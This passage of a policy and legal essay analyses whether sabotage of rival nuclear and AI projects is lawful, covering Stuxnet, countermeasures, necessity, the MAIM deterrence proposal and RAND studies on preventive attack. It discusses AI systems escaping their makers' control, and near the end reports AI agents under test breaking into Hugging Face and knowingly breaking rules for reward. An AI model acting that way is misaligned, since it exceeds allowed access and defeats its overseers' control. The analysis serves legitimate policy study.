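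According to ComplexDiscovery, the United States is unusual among NATO members in treating every use of force as an armed attack. On that view, if Stuxnet was a use of force, Iran could have responded with force, provided it could show that this was necessary to stop further attacks. But by the time Iran understood what had happened, it could probably have stopped them by cleaning its computers, so a missile strike would have looked like a reprisal.

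### The rules below force

Even if Stuxnet was not a use of force, it may have broken the rules on sovereignty and non-intervention. Sovereignty gives a state authority over its own territory, including the computers and machines there. Slovenia's government says that cyber activity violates a state's territorial sovereignty if it damages the state's infrastructure or stops it working. Most NATO members take a similar view. Britain, with some support from the United States, treats sovereignty as a general principle rather than a rule that a state can break, so on the British view Stuxnet was unlawful only if it broke some other rule.

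The most obvious rule to apply is non-intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another in matters that the other may decide freely. Governments most often cite election tampering as an example. The Government of Slovenia defines coercion as deliberately depriving a state of its ability to control or decide such matters, but adds that the intervention should aim to change the state's behaviour. Stuxnet fits the first part of that definition better than the second, because the attackers made no demand and Iran could not have known, while the operation stayed secret, that anyone wanted it to change course.

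Iran's freedom to decide whether to enrich uranium is also doubtful. A state may normally choose its own energy policy, but from 2006 the Security Council required Iran to suspend enrichment. The attackers could therefore argue that enrichment was no longer a purely internal matter. That argument would weaken a complaint about intervention, but not one about damage on Iranian territory.

### Self-defence and countermeasures

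The Security Council's resolutions did not authorise the sabotage, because the Council had imposed sanctions under the part of the Charter that covers measures short of armed force. The attackers would therefore have needed another legal justification.

Anticipatory self-defence requires an imminent attack, and there is no sign that one was imminent, even under the last-window test as its supporters limit it. Article 51 also requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council, and no state reported this operation. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice said that a failure to report may suggest that a state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defence, which weakens the self-defence claim for nearly any secret operation.

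Countermeasures look more promising at first. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997) sets out the conditions. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary abandoned its share of the work in 1989, and in 1992 Czechoslovakia dammed the river on its own territory and diverted most of the water. Slovakia, which inherited the dispute, argued that the diversion could be justified as a countermeasure.

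The Court said that a countermeasure must respond to an earlier wrongful act and be directed at the state responsible. The injured state must first have asked the other to stop or make reparation. The effects must be commensurate with the injury. Czechoslovakia met the first conditions, because Hungary had broken the treaty and ignored many requests to resume work. But Czechoslovakia had taken between 80 and 90 per cent of the water of a shared river, which the Court found disproportionate. The Court therefore did not need to apply a further condition, that the measure must aim to make the wrongdoer comply and so must be reversible.

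Some of these conditions favour the makers of Stuxnet. Iran had hidden nuclear work from inspectors and defied the Security Council's demand to stop enriching, so there was an earlier wrongful act. Other states had repeatedly asked Iran to stop. The malware reportedly broke machines that should not have been running, which makes the harm look fairly modest.

Stuxnet has trouble meeting the other conditions for a lawful countermeasure. Iran owed these duties to many states at once, and lawyers dispute whether a state that has suffered no special injury may take countermeasures. Lifting the measure would not repair a broken centrifuge. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then Britain's Attorney General, said that a state need not always give notice before a cyber countermeasure, because notice could expose its methods. That may excuse the lack of warning, but an operation that stays secret can hardly make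 a government comply if the government thinks it bought faulty centrifuges.

The strongest objection is that countermeasures may not involve the use of force, a limit included in the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. If Stuxnet was a use of force, the countermeasures argument fails even if the operation was proportionate. A lawyer defending the operation as a countermeasure would therefore first have to show that it was not a use of force, although all the Tallinn experts concluded that it was.

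A state that reasonably fears a peaceful but growing rival cannot use the argument. If a neighbour builds a bomber factory without breaching a treaty or any other obligation, it has committed no wrongful act for the state to answer, however dangerous the bombers may become.

### The plea of necessity

A state that pleads necessity admits that it broke an obligation but asks others to excuse the breach because it had no other way to protect an essential interest. It can make this plea even if the target committed no earlier wrong. The plea differs from the condition of necessity in self-defence, which limits a right that a state already has.

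Hungary claimed a state of "ecological necessity" to justify abandoning the Danube dams, fearing that the project would ruin the river's ecology and Budapest's drinking water. The International Court of Justice accepted that customary law allows a plea of necessity, but only in exceptional cases and under strict conditions. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. The state invoking necessity must not have helped to create the emergency, and it is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions.

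The Court accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest but rejected the rest of Hungary's case. Hungary had itself asked for more studies, and the judges held that uncertainty about a danger does not prove that one exists. Hungary also had other means, such as dumping gravel into the river to protect its bed or purifying water for Budapest. The higher cost of purification made no difference. Hungary had also helped to bring about the situation, partly by asking for faster work on the project a few months before it stopped work.

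States that act early can draw more support from the Court's remark that a distant peril can be imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. But this standard is very hard to meet. When the Court applied it to the slow effects of a dam, it found the danger too uncertain.

An Iranian bomb was not inevitable. Iran would have had to decide to build one, finish it without being stopped and then become willing to use it or threaten to use it. The United States judged in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work, which would have been strong evidence against inevitability. Iran is not known to have built a bomb since, but this doesn't prove that the forecast was wrong, because sabotage, sanctions, a nuclear agreement and air strikes may have prevented one. The measures other than sabotage also make it hard to claim that malware was the only means available.

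If Stuxnet was force, the plea faces a further obstacle. The Commission's draft, which the Court quoted, bars the plea when a state has breached a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot contract out of it. Brazil and Slovenia, among others, say that the ban on force is such a norm. Some lawyers reply that only the ban on graver uses of force, such as aggression, is peremptory, and the Commission's 1980 commentary left that question open. The Commission later cited the *Caroline* raid as an early example of the plea, though the law on force was different then.

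Hungary accepted that it would owe its partner compensation even if its plea of necessity succeeded. A government that pleaded necessity for Stuxnet would have to admit what it did, defend its forecast and probably pay for the centrifuges, so it would lose most of the advantages of acting secretly.

### What precedent does a secret attack set?

A covert operation adds little to customary law. In 2018 the International Law Commission explained that secret conduct cannot contribute to such law until other states know about it. Stuxnet became known, but its makers have claimed no right to use it. They may have stayed silent because they thought it was unlawful, or only to protect their methods and avoid retaliation.

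Covert action can set a clearer precedent when the state responsible is caught. In 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbour and killed a photographer. New Zealand caught two of the agents, and both governments then confirmed that the sabotage was wrong. New Zealand complained that France had violated its sovereignty. France admitted responsibility, and after a ruling by the UN Secretary-General it apologised and paid 7 million dollars.

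Iran did much less to pursue its case. In its 2021 position on cyber operations, Brazil observed that no state was generally understood to have claimed that a cyber attack had violated the ban on force. Iran had a possible route to the International Court of Justice through its 1955 friendship treaty with the United States, which remained in force until 2019. It had already used the treaty to sue over the American attacks on its oil platforms. The treaty was mainly about commerce, so a claim over Stuxnet would have been difficult, but Iran also sued the United States under it over frozen assets and sanctions.

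There are ordinary reasons for this restraint. To win a case, Iran would have had to show which machines had failed and why, which would have helped the attackers. It would also have needed better proof of who was responsible than a newspaper's unnamed sources. A formal claim that it had suffered an armed attack would have increased the pressure to respond with force. Iran may also have wanted to remain free to use cyberattacks itself. American officials blamed it for cyberattacks on American banks from 2011 and for malware that disabled about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco in 2012.

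Iran's silence is poor evidence that it accepted the sabotage as lawful. In 2020 its armed forces published a legal position that treats cyber operations causing grave and widespread physical damage as a use of force. The United States and Israel, which press reports say carried out the sabotage, have since endorsed a standard under which it was probably a use of force.

The political precedent is more encouraging to saboteurs. The attackers faced no legal penalty, and secrecy let Iran avoid open war without seeming to back down. Lindsay argues that cyber operations are most attractive when deterrence is working, because a state that fears open war looks for a milder option. He also thinks they help only slightly, and mainly strong states against weaker ones, because a weapon like Stuxnet is hard to build.

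Later sabotage at Natanz was more conspicuous. In April 2021 an explosion cut the plant's power and damaged centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel, called the attack nuclear terrorism in a letter to the UN and, within a week, began enriching uranium to 60 per cent for the first time.

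## How strong is the motive to sabotage a rival's AI project?

A government would have a strong motive to sabotage a rival's AI project if it believed the project would soon give the rival lasting dominance. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, still think preventive war over AI is unlikely. Covert sabotage of the kind reported at Natanz costs far less than a war, so governments may find it more tempting. But they would have to know which project to hit and when, and critics doubt they could.

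### Why states might turn to sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They predicted that no great power would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance, and that rivals would threaten to sabotage each other's projects. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which an attacker can expect to be destroyed in return.

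One motive for sabotage is the fear that a rival will control superintelligence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), which defends AI deterrence against its critics, explains the danger. A state with AI scientists better than any human could field new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even find a way to disable their nuclear forces. It could promise to use its AI only for peaceful purposes, but its rivals could not rely on that promise, which makes this an extreme case of Fearon's commitment problem. Russia, for example, would take no comfort from such a promise by the United States.

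They also fear that the rival will lose control of what it builds. They think this is most likely during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and design their own successors. Even the rival's allies would then have reason to worry, because a system that nobody controlled would threaten them too.

A state may fear that a rival will lose control of its AI even if the rival is not hostile, so the evidence of bad intentions that Vattel and Walzer required would be irrelevant. But if both governments thought recursive self-improvement would end in disaster, neither would want to start it. Sabotage is therefore tempting only if the rival thinks the risk is small or worth taking.

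Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises the prediction as cyberattacks on foreign data centres, or physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that the most advanced AI needs. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are highly vulnerable to both, because data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and security at most AI companies is lax. They add that a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. They want states to start with mild interference, giving the rival a chance to back down, and escalate only if it carries on.

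Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that they are describing how states will behave, not advocating attacks. But *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article that also sets out MAIM, says that the United States must make clear that destabilising rival projects "will provoke retaliation", and calls for stronger cyberattack capabilities. This is advice, even if its purpose is deterrence. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a LessWrong post, complained that the authors presented things they wanted as "inevitable to happen". Such predictions could add to the motive for sabotage, because a government that reads that its rivals are bound to sabotage its data centres may prepare to sabotage theirs.

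The idea of attacking data centres is older than MAIM. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development, with members willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that this assumes outsiders can detect dangerous progress and interrupt it before anyone builds AI smarter than humans. MAIM depends on the same assumptions but leaves each state to decide for itself when another has gone too far.

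### What RAND's researchers found

In their working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined whether such fears could lead to war. They focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. They considered the political consequences if rapid progress towards AGI continued, but did not try to judge whether it would.

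In his newsletter, Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in their framework:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems

A preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect a large shift in power that will leave them vulnerable to a hostile rival, and think they could stop it by force without suffering too much harm themselves. It is even more likely if they believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever gets it first will keep the lead.

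Burdette and Demelash applied the framework to three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. RAND's finding that the leader is the more likely attacker fits poorly with MAIM, which mainly predicts that a state falling behind will sabotage the leader.

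A state might have a stronger motive to attack a rival's AI project once it had AGI itself. It would then know what AGI could do, whereas a state that attacked before anyone had AGI would have to act on a forecast. The state with AGI might also have better weapons by then, which would make an attack easier. But the United States never attacked the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly.

RAND later published a revised version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Its summary has the same main findings but mostly refers to preventive attacks and military action, where the working paper referred to preventive wars. The new wording is better, since a state might bomb one data centre without intending a general war. Neither wording naturally covers secretly corrupting a training run. Covert sabotage could therefore be fairly common, as it has been between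 Israel and Iran, even if war were improbable.

Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, notes that officials who learn how powerful AI may become could be more inclined to attack, but keeping them ignorant seems reckless. RAND has some evidence of this inclination from its "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants advise a simulated National Security Advisor during an AI crisis. In the exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Real officials might be more careful, however, because players risk nothing by being aggressive.

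RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* draws on past shifts in power and on the spread of nuclear weapons. It concludes that uncertainty about AGI may make the pressure to act especially strong, but that not knowing how large or how close the danger is may also discourage leaders from taking great risks.

### Does the case fit Levy's conditions?

Levy expects the preventive motive to be strongest when the coming shift in power is large, fast and permanent, and MAIM assumes a shift that is all three. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would leave a nuclear power unable to deter an attack.

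Fearon disputes this in his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. As Rendall and colleagues summarise him, he argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. If he is right, a state that lost the race would keep its nuclear deterrent and have much less reason to strike first. But Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

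Wildeford and Delaney doubt the shift would be so large. They note that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, so neither may ever gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a small lead into a huge one before the other side caught up. The strength of the motive depends more on this disagreement than on any other, because without a recursion the AI competition looks like an ordinary arms race, and states usually get through those without attacking each other.

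When the gap is small, sabotage can also change who leads. Suppose China is three months ahead of the United States, and American malware sets it back six months. That delay would barely matter to a country building a bomber factory, but here it puts the United States three months ahead. It also gives China the motive that the United States had before, so unless one side stops, each has a reason to keep attacking the other.

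The time the victim needs to rebuild depends on what the attacker destroys. A bombed data centre might take years to replace, though a large country could move the work to another one. Corrupting a training run might set the victim back only weeks if engineers have kept a clean copy of an earlier version. In either case the researchers would keep their knowledge, as Iran's centrifuge experts did. Hendrycks and Khoja hope sabotage would give states some years to agree on a more stable arrangement, but do not claim it would hold a rival back for ever.

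The prospect of nuclear retaliation should weaken the motive for China or the United States to attack the other's AI projects openly. Iraq, Syria and Iran could not threaten such retaliation, and neither could the United Arab Emirates or Bahrain, where Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in March 2026. A government might still expect its rival to tolerate malware, as Iran tolerated Stuxnet, though a rival that thought its survival depended on AI might be less patient.

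Russia might be an exception to Levy's rule that weaker states seldom start preventive wars. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, because its AI programme is weak, might prefer such a war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. Japan made a similar choice when it attacked the United States in 1941, but the United States had no nuclear weapons then.

### Could a government see the danger in time?

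AI has no visible threshold like a reactor's start-up date or a level of uranium enrichment. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that even testers measure an AI system's abilities imprecisely. Two governments could look at the same data centre and disagree about whether it threatened them.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on *Superintelligence Strategy*, warns that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early. One of the three later argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is "no obvious threshold" for attacking. He adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in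 the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so a threat to do so is not credible.

Hendrycks and Khoja's list of weaknesses does not fully answer that last point. A state might well be able to disable one very large data centre, but shutting down a whole country's AI research would be much harder. The threat is more credible when the dangerous work is concentrated in a few places. If only three sites in the country can train the most advanced systems, a saboteur needs to reach only those three, but if fifty can, destroying three may start a war and do little to stop the work.

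Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is MAIM's red line, the step that would provoke sabotage. They agree that "AGI" would be too vague to serve as one, but argue that deterrence can work without an exact line. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not stated how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

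The comparison with the power grid is imperfect because a government knows when its own grid has failed, while a recursion would happen on computers inside another country, perhaps with no change that a satellite could detect. A government could tell from buildings and power use that a rival was running a lot of chips. But the red line depends on whether AI systems or human researchers are directing the work, and to learn that, the government would need a spy, stolen data or the rival's cooperation.

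Even good evidence might arrive too late. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If that time proved too short, they would have states agree on an earlier red line, which inspectors would have to check. An earlier line would give states more time, but it would also catch more projects that would never have become dangerous.

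Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead to war by mistake, but they attribute this danger to the race for superintelligence, not to MAIM. They propose inspections and regular talks to reduce it. This is a fair defence of their proposals, but it does not show that governments will get the inspections, since a state that thinks it is winning has little reason to let its rival in. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to change that state's mind, but a rival that cannot see much of the state's project has difficulty making precise threats.

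Poor visibility into a rival's project may weaken the motive for sabotage, but it can also lead a state that cannot wait for proof to attack on suspicion, as in Debs and Monteiro's model. Saboteurs who expect to go undetected may accept weaker evidence than a government that has to justify an air raid at the United Nations. They could also do more harm than they intended. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival's secret cyberattacks had already compromised its systems.

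### Would the threat make a rival stop?

MAIM is meant to prevent sabotage as well as explain it, since a rival that gives up its project leaves nothing to attack. But Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that abandons its project because of the threat loses about as much as it would if it continued and the sabotage succeeded, so it may as well continue.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 5. If saboteurs stop the project with probability *s*, carrying on is worth

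(1 − *s*) × 100 − 5,

and giving up is worth nothing. Carrying on is the better choice unless *s* is above 0.95. Few saboteurs could be that sure of success. The example even leaves out the possibility that the other side builds superintelligence instead, which would make giving up look worse.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would still be useful, because it makes the project more expensive. If the state had to spend another 25 on protecting its data centres, saboteurs would need to succeed only 70 per cent of the time to make it give up, though the protection would also make them less likely to succeed. They add that a state might give up the riskiest method but continue its AI research. If saboteurs attacked only recursions, a state could avoid attack by keeping people in charge of the research. Getting a state to accept slower research seems a more realistic aim for a threat than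 getting it to abandon the whole project.

That distinction works only if the saboteurs can tell the two kinds of research apart. If they might attack a cautious project by mistake, caution gives less protection.

### How near is such a shift?

Nobody has yet shown that AI research can run without people at the speed MAIM assumes, but the evidence has been moving in that direction. Rendall and colleagues think we may be seeing the early stages of an intelligence explosion, because AI agents that write code now play a crucial part in building AI. That is still AI-assisted research, which Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish from a recursion. Even people inside a company may struggle to tell when one becomes the other, as they hand over more of the work and check less of it.

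Forecasters also expect AI to outperform people sooner than they once did. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts whose combined estimate gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They report that many now expect this kind of AI within a decade, and that a few think it has already arrived. More than half of the experts surveyed saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

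Faster research would not immediately produce a stronger army. Sceptics point out that the military would still have to procure new inventions, have them produced and train soldiers to use them. If these steps took years, a rival would have time to copy or steal the inventions, and some analysts think espionage would make any lead short-lived. The preventive motive depends on the whole sequence happening quickly, from automated research to usable weapons, and there is much less evidence for the later steps than for the first. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) treats MAIM as an example of the hype about how military AI will affect deterrence.

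Political beliefs about AI may be changing faster than the evidence warrants. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is close to the belief that RAND's researchers consider most dangerous. To Rendall and colleagues, China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it into a race. They argue for efforts to make AI safer, alone and with other countries, because a race could end with the United States losing, with a war, or with nobody in control of the result.

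Governments could also weaken the motive by making it less frightening to lose the race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down. In Levy's terms, it makes the expected shift in power smaller, so leaders would have less to gain from attacking first. It would do little about the other fear behind MAIM, that a rival will lose control of its own AI system, because defences against the rival's weapons may not stop such a system.

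## Which category fits sabotage of an AI project that has attacked no one?

Sabotage of a rival's AI project is normally preventive, because the rival is not about to attack and the saboteur fears what it may do later. It would be preemptive only if the rival were about to use the AI in an attack. Sabotage meant to stop a system from escaping its makers' control fits neither category well, since there may be no enemy.

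### What the proponents call it

When Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors introduced MAIM in March 2025, they predicted that rivals would meet an aggressive bid for AI dominance with "preventive sabotage". Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that capable states would threaten to "preemptively sabotage" projects they saw as "imminent threats to their survival". They called MAIM a form of "AI preemption" and compared it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

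The comparison with Iran fits "preventive" better, since the strikes on Iran's enrichment plants were meant to stop a weapon that did not yet exist. Hendrycks and Khoja also say states would disrupt a project when they saw it as an imminent threat, "not in response to an attack". For them, the imminent event is the rival's dominance, but a rival that gained superintelligence would still have to decide to use it against someone.

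Critics of an AI race tend to use the older term, "preventive war". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists it among the catastrophic risks of such a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race, uses "preemption" differently, to mean deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI) before a rival does, which need not involve an attack.

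### What lawyers have written about attacking AI

The closest legal analysis predates MAIM. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* (2024), the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen ask whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to train AI. They conclude that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack or a use of force, which rules out self-defence. In most cases it does not unlawfully interfere in American affairs either, so the United States would have no legal basis for countermeasures.

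Corn and Jensen think the United States could sometimes lawfully sabotage Chinese AI. Poisoning training data would probably not amount to a use of force, and they know of no rule that forbids cyber sabotage as such. The remaining limit is the ban on coercive intervention. They think whether sabotage breaks that ban depends on the saboteur's purpose, and that corrupting data to dictate China's actions could be coercive.

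MAIM fits this legal opening badly. It is meant to make a rival give up certain research, which looks much more like coercion than secretly slowing a project without making a demand. MAIM also relies on threats, including threats to bomb data centres. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits both the threat and the use of force, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice said that a threat to use force is unlawful if carrying it out would be.

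Lawyers have written more about data centres since Iranian drones hit Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in early March 2026. According to Georgia Tech, no country had deliberately attacked commercial data centres in wartime before. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the sites supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The Intercept (2026) suggests that server farms working for the military may now have the same status as bomb factories, while Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) concludes that the Iranian attacks were likely war crimes. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), discusses whether the data itself could be a lawful target and whether staff could lose their protection as civilians.

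These questions concern how states may fight once a war has begun. The Just Security analysis of the strikes expressly sets aside whether Iran had a right to use force at all. A data centre that a military uses may be a lawful target during a war, but that doesn't give any state the right to start a war by bombing it.

### Four projects, five tests

The answer depends on what the rival is doing. Consider four projects:

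- A company in the rival country is training the most capable model yet, mainly for science and profit.
- A government-backed laboratory has handed its research to AI systems that are rapidly improving themselves, and the country's leaders talk of dominating the world.
- The rival has finished a powerful system and ordered its forces to use it within days to disable another state's nuclear weapons.
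- A laboratory with no hostile plans is about to complete a system that will probably escape its control.

| Project | *Caroline* formula | Elongated imminence | Walzer's sufficient threat | Levy's motive | Rules on covert cyber operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model | Not met | Not met | Not met | Preventive, if the saboteur fears decline | Breaking machines is unlawful force; code that breaks nothing may be lawful |
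| Rapid self-improvement and talk of dominance | Not met | Arguable, but probably not met | Probably not met | Preventive | Same as for the leading model |
| Disarming strike | Met, if nothing milder would work | Met, if nothing milder would work | Met | Preemptive | Self-defence can justify breaking machines |
| Likely escape | Not met | Poor fit, since nobody plans an attack | Not met | Neither | Same as for the leading model, with a better plea of necessity |

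A rival has less reason to strike the leading model than the bomber factory, because the factory can only make bombers, while the model may mostly write software and help design drugs. Nobody is planning an attack, so Webster's formula does not apply, and nearly all of Bethlehem's factors count against imminence. Wildeford and Delaney observe in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that governments regard training AI as normal and legitimate, but see firing missiles at data centres as "beyond the pale".

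A rival may still fear a commercial project. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on the Chinese military's reaction to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. That reaction helps explain why a rival might want to act preventively, but it does not show that the company or its government intends to injure anyone.

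Sabotage to stop a disarming strike is the clearest case of preemption, because the AI is by then a weapon with orders to attack, like the fuelled bombers. It could satisfy Webster's formula if hiding submarines, disconnecting command systems or confronting the rival would not be enough. Lawyers who read Article 51 strictly would still object, and Dinstein would ask whether the rival had irrevocably committed itself. The right would cover only what was needed to stop the attack, so the threatened state could disable the system assigned to the strike but not wreck every laboratory in the rival's country.

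Evidence of an imminent attack would be hard to get. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI development has no signal as unmistakable as a missile launch. An attack on nuclear command systems might begin without any visible movement of forces, so the threatened state would probably need to see the orders to attack.

### Can building AI be an armed attack?

A project whose AI is improving rapidly and whose leaders talk of dominance is the hardest to classify. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that seeking dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". Rehman and colleagues called threats to sabotage AI projects unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words better describe the bid for dominance, and that sabotage in response would help preserve a balance of power.

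European rulers defended wars against rising neighbours in the same way, but modern law gives the argument little support. Training a model uses no force, so it cannot be an armed attack. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice said that the only rules limiting a state's armaments are those the state has accepted. A leader who announced that he would use AI to conquer a neighbour might be making an unlawful threat of force. That would justify a complaint to the Security Council, but a threat is not yet an armed attack.

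Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do, and they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but a government cannot justify a strike today by citing a norm it expects other states to adopt later.

The case for calling the project an imminent threat is stronger under Bethlehem's factors. The possible harm is enormous, and there may be no later chance to prevent it. But the rival has no record of armed attacks, and nobody can say how likely an attack is. A recursion is also less certain and less close in time than supporters of the last-window test require.

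Oakley's test comes closer, because superintelligence could plausibly make a state too strong to attack, which he calls "strategic immunity" in his Lieber Institute article. But he has in mind a state that is building an arsenal and is willing to use it. A laboratory whose AI is improving itself has built no arsenal, though it might later help design one.

Walzer would want clearer evidence of hostile intent than talk of dominance, since he does not count boasts as a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state could obtain such evidence by demanding transparency and starting with mild sabotage. If the rival refused to negotiate and protected its project more heavily, this would be "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions".

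Vattel's demand for securities worked in much the same way and has the same weakness. A laboratory may refuse inspectors because it fears espionage, or strengthen its defences because another state has just sabotaged it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that a world of mutual sabotage needs security strong enough to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, yet weak enough for rival states to see and disrupt each other's work. A foreign government could see a laboratory's careful precautions against theft as a sign of belligerence.

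### When the danger is the AI itself

An AI system that is likely to escape its makers' control poses a different problem. The rival government may be friendly, and would be among the victims. Walzer's test is not met because nobody intends to injure anyone. Levy's motive does not apply because the danger is not a shift of power between states. Luban allows some preventive wars, but only against threats whose gravity comes from the target's deliberate acts.

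The *Caroline* affair is a partial analogy. Britain said that the American authorities could not or would not stop the men using American territory, and a state might say the same of a government that had lost control of an AI. But those men had already opened fire on Canada. Before the AI escapes, it has attacked no one, and self-defence against an attack that no person or group is planning would stretch Article 51 further than any government has.

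The plea of necessity fits better, since it does not require an enemy. A state would have to show a grave and imminent peril, and experts disagree about whether one exists. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That is reason for serious concern, but it falls well short of showing that a particular project will cause a catastrophe. The developer's own tests might provide much stronger evidence if outsiders could see them.

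*Article XII*, part of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty against superintelligence, would settle the question by agreement. It declares that developing superintelligence anywhere would threaten all parties, and that self-defence under Article 51 "may require pre-emptive actions". A party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build it could sabotage the project, seize chips or destroy hardware. Except in emergencies, the party would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It would also have to explain the action publicly, say when it would stop, and submit to a review by the treaty's executive council.

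Such a treaty might make an attack on a party's data centre lawful, because consent is a recognised exception to the ban on force. But the draft also authorises action against states that have not joined. A treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never accepted it, and the Charter prevails over any conflicting treaty. Here "pre-emptive" means before a dangerous system exists, which is earlier than preemption normally allows.

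### Has the project really attacked no one?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI and METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published reports on the incident. Rendall and colleagues cite these reports as evidence that AIs will knowingly break rules to get a reward.

If the agents had broken into a company or ministry in China, the claim that the American project had attacked no one would no longer be quite true, but the break-in alone would not give China a right of self-defence. Stealing or reading files is not an armed attack, and the agents had no plan to injure the country. International law also normally holds a state responsible for a private company's acts only if the state directed or controlled them, or later adopted them as its own.

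The American government might still be in the wrong if it knew that such intrusions kept happening and did nothing, because a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate foreign states' rights. China could then demand that the United States stop the intrusions, and might be entitled to take countermeasures if it refused. The intrusions would also support the fear that a more capable system could escape, though agents that break out of a test are far from a superintelligence that nobody can stop.

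A government that already wanted to sabotage its rival could describe a series of AI intrusions as a continuing attack, much as the United States cited earlier attacks by Iran and its allies to argue that a conflict was already under way. Assessing the government's claim would require knowing how much damage the intrusions had done and who had ordered them.

### The last-chance argument

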